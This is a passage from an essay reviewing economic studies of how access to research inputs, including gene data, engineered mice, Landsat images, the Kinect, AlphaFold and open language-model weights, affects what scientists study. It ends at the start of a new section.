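Research fell even though Celera's terms let academics use the data free of charge for non-commercial research. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Others may have avoided the data because they hoped for a commercial application later. A research exemption can therefore deter some of the researchers it covers, and releasing model weights for research use only may have the same effect.

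Williams also points out that scientists may have moved to other genes instead of doing less research. If so, her estimate measures how strongly access conditions affect which problems scientists choose, and it overstates how much research was lost. She cannot tell from her data how much of each occurred.

The later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), finds no comparable effect. It matches the gene sequences claimed in US patent applications with later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes were already more valuable than others before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would make patents look harmless or even helpful. The study instead compares genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and also uses the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. By both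 methods, it finds that gene patents had on average no quantitatively important effect on follow-on research.

The most likely explanation is that the two restrictions kept different things from researchers. A patent application publishes the sequence, so a scientist can read it and start work, and patent owners rarely pursue academics for experiments. Celera's users had to accept a contract before they saw the data, and they could not pass it on. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, treats disclosure as a separate way that patents affect research, which may offset some of the harm from exclusion. Surveys cited in Williams's Celera study also indicate that academic biologists change projects when they cannot get materials, data or software.

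The mice fit this explanation. Utah's patent on the knock-out method was broad, but the mice were easy to get, so Murray and colleagues could use them as the unrestricted comparison group. DuPont's patents had an effect because the company backed them with a licence and, for Cre-lox, kept the animals scarce. No study has tested the explanation directly, and an average effect near zero could still hide harm from a few strictly enforced patents. Still, the evidence suggests that who owns an input matters less to researchers than whether they can get it and what they must agree to first. By that standard, an API is more like Celera's database than a gene patent, because users see only what the owner serves them, on the owner's terms.

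### Living libraries, satellite images and a games controller

Access also depends on someone storing a material and sending it out, as biological resource centres do for cells, microbes and other living materials. In *A Penny for your Quotes?*, a 2007 presentation, Furman and Stern argue that without affordable access researchers must reinvent what others have already made. A centre's effect is hard to measure because scientists tend to deposit their most important materials, which would attract more research wherever they were kept. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern therefore study materials that moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. They compare the change in citations to the associated articles after the move with the change for similar articles whose materials did not move, and find that deposit increased later research.

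A centre also certifies that its samples are correctly labelled, so some of the increase may reflect trust in the material rather than access alone. Stern told MIT News that making materials available improves the precision of later results as well as lowering their cost. Model weights offer a modest equivalent, because researchers who download an official copy can be sure they are working on the same model as everyone else who did so.

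Satellite images offer a closer parallel to weights, since they are digital files that cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. The US government's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In the 1980s the government handed sales to a private company, which charged thousands of dollars for an image. The government later cut prices and lifted limits on sharing. *Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examines the effect on about 24,000 publications covering almost 3,000 places. Cheaper access led to more and better research, and the gains were largest for scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions. The newcomers tended to study neglected regions near home and introduced new topics.

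This is the clearest case in which a change in who did research also changed what they studied. A scientist in Kenya could widen the subject by studying Kenya, even if she had no special taste for novelty. The main reason to doubt this inference is that computers and image-processing software were also becoming cheaper, which would have helped newcomers even if the images had stayed at their old prices.

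Companies benefited from Landsat as well. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) compares regions that received usable images at different times. The timing varied partly because clouds happened to cover some regions when the satellite passed. The rate of significant gold discoveries nearly doubled once a region had been mapped, and smaller firms increased their share of the finds.

These studies mostly count newcomers to an input and do not show whether established researchers change what they study. The release of Microsoft's Kinect provides a test. The Kinect went on sale in November 2010, for about $150, as a motion-sensing controller for the Xbox games console. Programmers soon worked out how to connect it to ordinary computers, which gave laboratories a cheap sensor for work that had previously needed costly equipment and specialist skill. Researchers had little reason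 to plan for this, because the Kinect was not designed for research.

*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) tracks computer scientists and electrical engineers before and after Kinect arrived. It uses topic modelling, a machine-learning method that infers a paper's subjects from its words, to measure how much each researcher's later papers differ from their earlier ones. Afterwards, researchers published more, covered a wider range of subjects and moved further from their previous work. These effects appeared among researchers who already studied motion sensing and were stronger among those who did not.

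Kinect is thus evidence that a cheap tool can redirect existing researchers, which the mouse citations could not establish. But part of the measured distance may come from the tool and not from the question, because a paper that uses a Kinect will use words such as "depth" and "gesture" that are missing from the author's earlier papers. Researchers in a fast-moving field also change subjects for other reasons, and if those most drawn to gestures in 2010 were already changing subjects, the measured shift would include changes that the Kinect did not cause.

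### The cases compared

The table summarises the direct evidence. A dash means the studies discussed here give no clear estimate. The table omits resource centres because their effect reflects both access and certification.

| Input | Entry | Diversity | Applied work | Incentives upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered mice | More new authors and institutions | More new keywords and journals | Up after the Onco agreement, unchanged after Cre-lox | No fall in new mice |
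| Celera's genes | – | – | Fewer diagnostic tests under restriction | – |
| Gene patents | – | – | No important effect on average | – |
| Landsat images | More authors from poorer countries and lower-ranked institutions | More regions and topics | More gold discoveries | – |
| Kinect | Strongest response from outside motion sensing | Researchers moved further from earlier work | – | – |

The most consistent finding is that when an input became easier to obtain, people from outside the original group of users took it up and applied it to other subjects. The evidence on applied work is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on what had been holding that work back. The incentives column has only one entry, which concerns people who were not working mainly for profit. None of the cases shows that opening an input favours the problems with the greatest social value, and Landsat helped both ecologists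 and gold miners.

### How far weights resemble these inputs

People can copy model weights at almost no cost and use them without further help from the maker, as they could with the inputs that had the largest effects. Weights have both properties to a greater degree than mice. Someone has to breed and ship a mouse, and the NIH agreement barred non-profit laboratories from passing Cre-lox mice they received from NIH to third parties. Under a permissive licence, anyone with a copy of the weights can give it to anyone else. Researchers entered the affected fields after the mouse agreements and the Landsat price cuts, so they should enter at least as quickly after an open release.

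The effect of releasing model weights may not last as long as the effect of opening access to mice. The effect on mouse research kept growing for years after the agreements, because a mouse with a given gene switched off was as useful in 2006 as in 1998. Meta, by contrast, replaced its first LLaMA model with Llama 2 after five months. Murray and colleagues measured the full effect only from the second calendar year after each agreement, to allow time for experiments and publication. A study of LLaMA on the same schedule would begin after most researchers had moved to a newer model. Methods developed on an old model often carry over to its successors, so the research may continue after researchers stop using that model, but counting citations to it would then miss much of this work.

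Using model weights also takes computing power. Scientists could open a Landsat image on an ordinary computer, which is partly why those at poorer institutions gained so much when images became cheaper. The largest open models are expensive to run, so their new users are more likely to come from well-equipped laboratories and companies. Smaller models are more like Landsat images in this respect because they need less computing power.

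Substitutes are also easier to find for open language models. A biologist who needs a mouse with one gene disabled in the liver may have only one strain to choose from, and a researcher who wanted to study a gene sequenced by Celera couldn't use a different gene instead. Someone who wants to fine-tune a language model can usually choose from several families, so the first good open model of its kind should redirect more research than the fifth. AlphaFold had few substitutes when it was released, so it is more like the mice in this respect.

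Finally, DuPont gave up very little revenue, because academics had mostly refused its licence and companies went on paying. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence, by contrast, lets competitors use a model it paid to train. The finding that scientists kept making new mice is therefore weak evidence about whether companies will keep training models to give away.

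## AlphaFold: one model opened, its successor restricted

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, in July 2021. Economists have measured its effect on research direction more closely than that of any other AI model. Biologists keep public lists of known proteins, the experiments run on them and many of the papers about them, so economists can see which proteins researchers neglected as well as which they studied. Nobody has a comparable list of the questions researchers could have asked about language models. When DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it at first offered the model only through a website, which allows a rough comparison between an open release and a restricted one.

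### Protein structures and the 2021 release

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape, or structure, largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Researchers can read the order of the amino acids from DNA cheaply, but finding the structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, put the number of distinct structures that researchers have solved and published at about 130,000, less than 0.1 per cent of known proteins.

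AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from the order of its amino acids. It aligns this sequence with those of related proteins in other species to find positions that tend to change together during evolution, since these are probably close together in the folded protein. In a contest held every two years, teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40 on a 100-point accuracy scale. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. The assessors had long treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

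In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and weights for AlphaFold 2. That month it also opened a free database, run with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, of 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. By July 2022 the database held more than 200 million. Each prediction includes a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid in the chain.

Most biologists had little use for the weights, because they could look up the shape of a human protein in the database without running the model. The weights matter more to people who want to predict the structure of a protein that is missing from the database, such as one they have designed, or to adapt or study the model. The studies of AlphaFold2 therefore mainly measure the effect of releasing a model's predictions for free, and they are not a clean test of open weights. Because they compare some proteins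 with others, they would also miss any research on the model itself that the weights made possible. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to the database would be a free archive of its answers to every question researchers were likely to ask.

### More papers on unsolved proteins

An AlphaFold prediction added little for a protein whose structure experimenters had already solved, but it was often the first structural information anyone had about an unsolved one. Hill and Stein use this difference as a natural experiment. Their data cover 546,646 proteins in SwissProt, a database in which trained biologists link each protein to the papers that add important knowledge about it. About 8 per cent of these proteins had a solved structure before the release. Hill and Stein exclude papers that report a new structure because they want to know what happened to the rest of protein science.

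From 2021 to 2024, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on solved ones, depending on how papers that cover several proteins are counted. By 2024 the difference had reached 35 to 40 per cent. It appeared in papers on what proteins do, how cells produce them, how they interact and how they contribute to disease. One laboratory had spent years trying to understand how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. It used AlphaFold2 to obtain the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown, then showed by experiment that Tmem81 belongs to a group of sperm proteins that recognises the egg.

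These figures are relative, so they show a change of direction but not how much total research grew. Other numbers in the study allow a rough estimate of the size of the change. Before the release, a solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one on average, but unsolved proteins were more than 11 times as numerous, so together they accounted for roughly 40 to 55 per cent of the papers. A relative increase of 22 per cent, in the middle of Hill and Stein's range, raises that share by about five percentage points. This is a substantial shift for a large field in three years, though most of the papers would have covered the same kinds of protein without the release.

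Hill and Stein also checked whether the papers cited AlphaFold. By 2024 about 2 per cent did, and the rate was about 50 per cent higher for papers on unsolved proteins. That difference fits their explanation, but the low overall rate is a problem for it. If research on solved proteins did not fall, a relative increase of 35 per cent means that about a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would not otherwise have existed, and far fewer than that cite the model. Hill and Stein suspect that many researchers use AlphaFold without citing it. Some papers may also have followed from earlier ones that did use AlphaFold2. Even so, other causes could explain part of the increase.

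A second test supports the direction of the effect but does not measure its size precisely. DeepMind published no predictions for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids. Among short unsolved proteins, research on those with a prediction grew far more than research on those without one. The sample was so small that the estimate for 2024 ranges from 2 to 200 times as much research.

Hill and Stein detected no similar shift towards unsolved proteins in early drug research, where chemists test whether candidate drug molecules act on a particular protein. The evidence is weak, because only 1 per cent of the proteins in the sample had any such test on record between 2017 and 2024, and drug companies keep many of their results private. But a real delay is plausible, because chemists look for a drug only after someone has connected the protein to a disease. With HIV, for example, researchers first found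 that disabling one of the virus's enzymes made it non-infectious, then solved the enzyme's structure in 1989, and regulators approved a drug against it in 1995. AlphaFold2 made structures easy to obtain for thousands of proteins that nobody had connected to a disease. As with the engineered mice, the response of applied research seems to depend on what else limits it.

### Experiments continued

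Hill and Stein find that experimenters kept depositing new structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold2's release, up to early 2024. Many people had expected the model to put them out of work. More than 60 per cent of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so experimenters were not simply finishing old projects. The leading journals continued to publish the results at about the same rate.

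One reason structural biologists keep doing experiments is that a prediction cannot fully replace one. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of the amino acids AlphaFold2 places with very high confidence are in the wrong position. The model also tends to predict a protein's usual shape, whereas an experimenter may want to know how that shape changes when a drug attaches. Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that structural biologists keep doing experiments because that is what they are trained to do.

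The predictions also made the experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out the structure from the pattern in which they scatter. The pattern lacks some of the information they need, which they usually supply by molecular replacement, using the solved structure of a similar protein as a starting model. A predicted structure can serve as the starting model instead. Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024), in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, describe this as a huge expansion in the range of proteins on which the method works. Hill and Stein's data support this. Before the release, crystallographers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no solved relative than for proteins with one, and by early 2024 the difference was below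 ten points.

### Which experiments grew

Mohnen and Gans examine the experiments in more detail, using deposits for 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. Almost every protein received a prediction, so they compare proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicted well. "Coverage" is the share of a protein's amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70. In outline, their model is

expected deposits in a year = exp(protein effect + year effect + β × after × coverage + after × controls)

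where "after" equals 1 from 2022 onwards. The controls allow for large, famous or already much-studied proteins following a different course after the release. For all deposits β is about 0.34, so a fully covered protein gained about 41 per cent relative to one with no coverage (exp(0.34) ≈ 1.41).

| Type of deposit | Change at full coverage |
|---|---|
| All deposits | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | +64% |
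| Structures showing a protein in a new shape | +41% |
| Structures with a biologically relevant molecule attached | +22% |
| First structure in a group of similar proteins | −49% |
| Structures with a fold new to the archive | −62% |

Average coverage is 87 per cent, so few proteins have coverage near zero. Comparing the best-covered quarter of proteins with the worst-covered quarter stays closer to most of the data, and gives increases of 14 per cent for all deposits and 21 per cent for follow-up deposits.

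After AlphaFold2's release, first structures of unsolved proteins fell by an estimated 31 per cent, from a base of about two proteins in every thousand each year. Mohnen and Gans also find a fall when they treat 2016 as the release year, so part of the decline had begun before AlphaFold2. The first structures that researchers did produce were more often of proteins with a close relative that had already been solved.

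This pattern fits Mohnen and Gans's theory, in which a free prediction makes some experiments less worthwhile and others cheaper. The largest increase among follow-up deposits is harder to interpret: structures that repeated a known shape and added nothing new by their criteria rose by 176 per cent. Researchers may have been checking predictions that a lot depended on, or they may have deposited repetitions because these had become cheap to produce. The data cannot fully separate these explanations.

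Follow-up deposits also rose more among laboratories that had already worked on the protein (138 per cent) than among those that had not (58 per cent). With the mice and the Kinect, outsiders responded most. Even with a prediction, a laboratory still has to produce the protein, purify it and buy time on expensive equipment. Laboratories that have worked on the protein before already know how to do much of this, which is a likely reason for the difference.

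Mohnen and Gans are concerned that AlphaFold2 may draw effort away from experiments on remote proteins by making other experiments more attractive. Developers train structure predictors on the archive, so experiments on remote proteins would extend the range of later models, but the laboratories doing them do not receive most of that value. If an experiment's value to future models is *τ* and the laboratory takes account of only a share *θ* of it, the missing reward is (1 − *θ*) × *τ*. The other experiments also produce useful training data, on new shapes and attached molecules, and Mohnen and Gans do not claim that later models will be worse overall.

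### Why the studies differ

The main results of the two papers are compatible because they measure different outcomes. Suppose a biologist looks up the predicted shape of an unsolved protein, guesses its function and confirms the guess with experiments on living cells. Hill and Stein would count the resulting paper because it is about an unsolved protein. Mohnen and Gans's main result would not include this work, since it counts first structures and nobody has deposited one. The prediction may even be why nobody has, if it answered the question well enough. Research can therefore spread to unsolved proteins while the number of first structures stays flat. Mohnen and Gans also find a positive but smaller effect on publications.

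The two papers are harder to reconcile on the total number of deposits, which Hill and Stein find nearly unchanged and Mohnen and Gans find 41 per cent higher. This is partly because the 41 per cent compares well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, and such a gap can open even when the total is steady. In that case, though, well-predicted proteins should make up a growing share of deposits. Hill and Stein looked for this trend and found that the average confidence score of deposited proteins had, if anything, dropped by a point. In Mohnen and Gans's own raw data, total deposits rose most for the worst-predicted proteins. They attribute this to improvements in electron microscopes, which let researchers solve large proteins that AlphaFold2 happens to predict less well. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the 41 per cent depend on having controlled for those improvements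 correctly. Mohnen and Gans's data also run to 2025, and the effect was still growing, so Hill and Stein may have stopped too early to see some of it.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, report a finding that conflicts more directly with Mohnen and Gans. They call a structure novel if nobody had deposited one for a closely similar protein more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the novel share of each project's structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently, the same proteins for which Mohnen and Gans find no rise in first structures.

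Some of the disagreement comes from how novelty is defined. Sun and colleagues treat two proteins as similar if they share at least 70 per cent of their sequence, so a protein that shares half its sequence with a solved one still counts as novel. Mohnen and Gans use a looser threshold of 50 per cent, so they would count that protein's first structure as filling in the known map. They find that AlphaFold2 slightly encouraged such work, while first structures in new groups fell by about half.

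The two studies also use different methods. Sun and colleagues compare the field with a projection of its past trend, but a falling share may level off for many reasons. They also show that papers citing AlphaFold2 study more novel proteins than other papers do, but researchers with an unfamiliar protein have the most reason to use the model, whatever led them to that protein. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins within the same years, which removes influences common to the whole field. However, confident predictions are not randomly distributed across proteins, and their estimate for first structures fails the 2016 test.

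Sun and colleagues agree with Hill and Stein about the wider literature. Among papers that use protein structures, the share on genes whose proteins had no solved structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend by 2025. A comparison with papers that do not use structures gives 5.2 points. Two teams using different collections of papers have thus found that researchers who use structures turned towards less familiar proteins, but it is still unsettled whether those who produce structures did the same. Hill and Stein also mention work by Qian, who finds that experimenters move away from the proteins AlphaFold2 predicts best, which differs from both teams' accounts.

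### An earlier tool that needed a template

Sun and colleagues suggest that a tool's effect on direction depends on where it helps most. For a project at distance *z* from existing knowledge, they define the gain as

*r*(*z*) = chance of success with the tool ÷ chance of success without it

In an invented example, a tool raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent on familiar problems and from 5 to 20 per cent on remote ones. That multiplies the chance by 1.2 on familiar problems and by 4 on remote ones, so some researchers will switch to remote problems, even though the tool is still more reliable on familiar ones. If the proportional gain is larger on familiar problems, they will switch to those instead.

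Phaser, a program released in 2003, favoured work on proteins similar to ones already solved. It automates molecular replacement, which at that time needed a starting model from a similar protein whose structure had been solved by experiment. Kim (2023), in *Shortcuts to Innovation*, sorted proteins into 6,944 groups by similarity. About 9 per cent of the groups contained a solved structure by 1998 and so could benefit from Phaser. After 2003 these groups gained about 7 per cent more structures a year than the others. As a check, Kim found that the increase came only from structures solved by molecular replacement.

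The additional structures were technically good, but biologists learned less from them. In the groups that Phaser could help, the number of structures in the most accurate third rose by 14 per cent. The number that never led to a publication rose by 9 per cent, and fewer structures were of the kind cited in later patents. Researchers had concentrated on areas where solved structures already existed, much as in the streetlight effect, except that here the program technically required those structures.

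AlphaFold2 removed this requirement by supplying a starting model for almost any protein. Mohnen and Gans's results suggest that, for first structures, crystallographers mostly did not then move to proteins less similar to known ones. They should have done so if the lack of templates had been their main constraint. Perhaps the prediction that made a remote protein easier to solve also made solving it less worthwhile.

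### AlphaFold 3 on a website

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of it, described the model in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but published neither code nor weights. Researchers could use it on a website for non-commercial purposes, with a limit of 10 requests a day that DeepMind later raised to 20. According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, users could choose only from a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not test a new drug candidate. Isomorphic Labs was meanwhile using the model on its own drug projects.

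DeepMind had a commercial reason for the limits. *Nature* reported, in a passage reprinted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, that the company said a website balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests. *Nature*'s editor cited biosecurity, among other considerations, in defending the journal's decision to publish without code. But John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold2, told reporters that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small additional risk.

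The restrictions affected some kinds of research much more than others. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told GEN that the website would serve a cell biologist interested in one or two proteins but was nearly useless to method developers, who need to run thousands of predictions. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University said that without the weights or a reproduction, researchers could not study where AlphaFold 3 succeeds and fails and what it had learned, as many had done with AlphaFold2. Outsiders could get predictions from the model but could not examine it, as with a closed language model used through an API.

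Dunbrack and nine other scientists wrote to *Nature* in protest. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that Dunbrack had repeatedly asked for the code while reviewing the AlphaFold 3 paper and never received it. The letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024), recalled that other scientists had extended and modified AlphaFold2's open code for new purposes. More than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of May. DeepMind promised a release for academic use within six months.

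On 11 November 2024, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, as it had promised. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and they had to apply. The terms, quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), limit both the weights and the model's output to non-commercial use by bodies such as universities, charities and government agencies, so biotechnology companies still could not use either.

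### Was the rebuilding wasted?

Several teams had already started to build their own versions. DeepMind's paper included pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the method in ordinary notation, and AlQuraishi's group began working from it within weeks. *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* (Callaway, 2024), a June article in *Nature*, described researchers' efforts to create fully accessible versions. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September, two months before DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 weights. Researchers at MIT followed with Boltz-1 in November, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, produced Protenix at about the same time. The consortium that includes AlQuraishi's group released a preview version of OpenFold3 in October 2025.

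Much of this work duplicated DeepMind's. Four teams used staff time and computing power to reach roughly the point DeepMind had already reached, working from largely the same public data and the same published description. If DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 without restrictions in May 2024, at least some of these people would have worked on something else, like the researchers in the earlier logit example who stop rebuilding a closed model once the original is free.

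The restriction was only one reason for rebuilding AlphaFold 3. AlQuraishi's group had also rebuilt AlphaFold2, even though its weights were open, because DeepMind had not published the training code and the group wanted to retrain the model on selected data. Using their version, OpenFold, they found that a model trained only on proteins containing one common local shape, the helix, could still roughly predict another, the sheet. Nobody could have learned this from the finished weights alone. AlQuraishi gave a similar reason for rebuilding AlphaFold 3, which was to let others train new variants, including on private data. Some of the later work would probably have gone ahead whatever DeepMind had done.

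The rebuilt models also gave people things they could not get from DeepMind. Companies can use Boltz-1 freely, and its training code is public. Chai-1 can make predictions without first aligning the sequences of related proteins, and it can use laboratory measurements as hints. In 2025 the Boltz team released a second model that also estimates how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 does not. Independent versions also let scientists check DeepMind's method. Stephanie Wankowicz, the first author of the protest letter, told Science News in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that a computational product is hard to evaluate without the raw information behind it.

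The field now has several open models that do not depend on DeepMind. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (May 2026) described another, ESMFold2, which anyone may use commercially. By then, Isomorphic Labs had presented a new model that was substantially better at predicting how proteins interact, but kept it private. If the rebuilding left the field with more people who can train such models, some of its value will appear only in their later work. However, one could say the same of any duplicated effort, and the claim would need evidence.

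Nobody appears to have measured how much effort went into the rebuilding, or what the same people would otherwise have done. A study could take methods researchers who had published on AlphaFold2 and compare how many turned to reproduction after May 2024 with how many did after July 2021. Another study could compare research on the small molecules on the website's fixed list with research on other molecules. Researchers could use the website to study how proteins bind only the listed molecules, so a lasting effect of restricted access should appear as a gap between the two. The gap would have had little time to develop, because Chai-1 accepted other molecules only four months after the website opened.

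## What experiments weights make possible

Researchers can't run some experiments on closed language models, just as they can't on AlphaFold 3 through its website. Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on published papers to identify eight ways of using a language model. Five always need the weights, two usually do, and one does not.

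### How CSET built the list

Miller and colleagues chose eight open model families, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Llama 3 in April 2024, mainly for their popularity and benchmark scores. They searched titles and abstracts for each family's name and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited results for each, which gave 557 papers, or 516 without duplicates. They then removed papers that only mentioned a model or only prompted it. In the remaining 258 papers (242 without duplicates), researchers did something they could not have done through an API, judging by what OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed.

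For comparison, the team reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. In 129 of them, researchers had used one of these closed models, always by prompting it. Because none had fine-tuned it, the team searched separately for fine-tuning and found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, for a total of 137.

The table lists the uses. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers combined several.

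| Use | Access needed | A question it can answer | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Website or API | How often does the model write correct code? | Not counted |
| Fine-tuning | Weights; an API for simple cases | Can a small dataset teach the model a new skill? | 67% |
| Examination | Weights; an API shows very little | Which parts of the model produce an answer? | 27% |
| Compression | Weights | How far can the model shrink before it gets worse? | 27% |
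| Modification | Weights | Does a change to its workings make it faster? | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Weights | Can a mainly English model learn Spanish well? | 8% |
| Combination | Weights | Can two specialised models do a job that neither can do alone? | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Weights | How fast does the model run on a phone? | 1% |

### What researchers do

A lot of research requires only prompting, which means sending a model inputs and studying its outputs. One group tested the code written by 26 models, open and closed, and another collected more than a million pieces of feedback from GPT-4 for training other models. An API is still better than a website for this kind of research. A team that tested GPT-4's mathematics through the website could not tell which version it was using or control how random the answers were.

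Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 gave it new data, such as mathematics questions with answers. An API may be enough for researchers who only want to add data. One team fine-tuned GPT-3 through an API, as well as the first LLaMA, on 3,600 invented statements of the form "A is B", and found that neither model could then infer that B is A. Other papers tried new training methods. In 2021, researchers at Stanford adapted GPT-2 to particular tasks while leaving most of its weights unchanged, and they needed the weights because they were changing the training method. More than 4,000 later papers have cited their method.

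Continued pretraining resumes the model's original training on a large body of new text and usually changes most or all of the weights. Researchers have done this to GPT-2 with Spanish text and to Llama 2 with medical articles and guidelines. Fine-tuning APIs don't accept that much data. Continued pretraining takes far more computing power than fine-tuning, which may be why so few papers included it.

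Researchers can examine a model by reading its weights or the intermediate numbers it computes, as is typical in interpretability research. One team tracked how weights changed during training to estimate which examples had influenced the model's behaviour. Another worked out how certain layers build up a prediction of the next word.

Researchers compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, deleting some weights, or training a smaller model on the internal numbers of a larger one. NVIDIA researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 to 8 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model from 8 to 4 billion. Another group found that Llama 3's performance fell significantly when they stored its weights at very low precision.

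Combination means joining models or parts of models. Researchers at Cairo University connected a model trained on chest X-rays to a language model so that the pair could draft a radiologist's report. Modification covers any other change to how a model works. In 2022 a university team found a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another, and tried it on GPT-2. At least seven other papers in the sample used their method.

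Hardware benchmarking measures how well a device runs a given model. Only three papers in the sample report it, one using a MacBook and a Xiaomi phone, but companies do much more of it than the number of publications suggests. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, has added OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b to MLPerf, its set of AI hardware tests. Participants run the same model on their own machines and must reach fixed scores in mathematics, science and coding, so they cannot gain speed by running a degraded copy.

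### A boundary that developers can move

An operation "needs weights" in this list because companies do not offer it to outsiders. A developer's own staff can do all eight operations with a closed model, and the company could let outsiders do more or fewer of them through an API. In June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted up to 512 megabytes of data and offered three training methods, a few settings and some summary measures of progress. OpenAI had halved the data limit while Miller and colleagues were working on their study.

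OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other companies may still sell fine-tuning, and Google does for some of its models, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. But for OpenAI customers, open weights will soon offer a larger advantage than they did in 2025, even if no one has released a better open model. A study that compares open and closed access therefore has to record what the API allowed at the time.

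Developers sometimes give deeper access to outsiders they choose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites tests that American and British government institutes ran before models were on sale, and pilots with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. It describes outside access to the internals of leading closed systems as "currently highly limited".

### Why the shares do not show a change of direction

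The 67 per cent is fine-tuning's share of the papers that needed the weights, because Miller and colleagues had already removed those that only prompted an open model. It therefore doesn't show that open models turned researchers toward fine-tuning. Suppose 1,000 papers use Llama 2. The method would give 67 per cent if 100 of them needed the weights and 67 of those involved fine-tuning, and also if 900 needed the weights and 603 involved fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would account for 6.7 per cent of all work with the model in the first case and 60.3 per cent in the second.

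The way papers were selected probably also skews the sample toward techniques and away from applications. A paper qualified only if its title or abstract named the model, and researchers who build a medical tool on Llama may mention Llama only in the methods section. Miller and colleagues see no reason to think the papers they missed use models differently. But they also ranked papers by citations, and researchers are more likely to cite a technique they can reuse, like the faster attention method, than a tool built for one hospital.

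Most importantly, nobody observed what the same researchers would have done without the release. The Stanford team might have tested its method on another open model, and the group with the Spanish text might have trained a small model from scratch or dropped the project. The study shows which experiments become possible, but showing that the release changed what researchers chose to work on would take further evidence.

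Two larger studies included papers whether or not their experiments needed weights. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, analysed 522,248 papers citing foundation models, which are large pretrained models that others can adapt to many tasks. Of the models that scientists adopted from 2019 onwards, 78 per cent were open. Scientists customised the model in 40 per cent of cases when it was open and in 18 per cent when it was closed. This fits the idea that weights encourage customisation, but scientists who already planned to customise a model had good reason to pick an open one. Vision models made up 62 per cent of all use, so these figures are weak evidence about language models in particular. Closed models were also catching up in use without customisation, which grew by 423 per cent a year from 2020 to 2023, from a small base, compared with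 24 per cent for open models.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers only language models, in 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of papers that relied on a single model family used an open one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2 per cent included at least one open family. These figures count every kind of use, so prompting Qwen through a hosting company counts the same as rewriting its layers. Much of the growth in open-model use could therefore be the same research done on different models. Dunivin also warns against reading the growth as a turn toward open science, because cost, performance and language all affect which model researchers choose.

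### Evidence from inside the model

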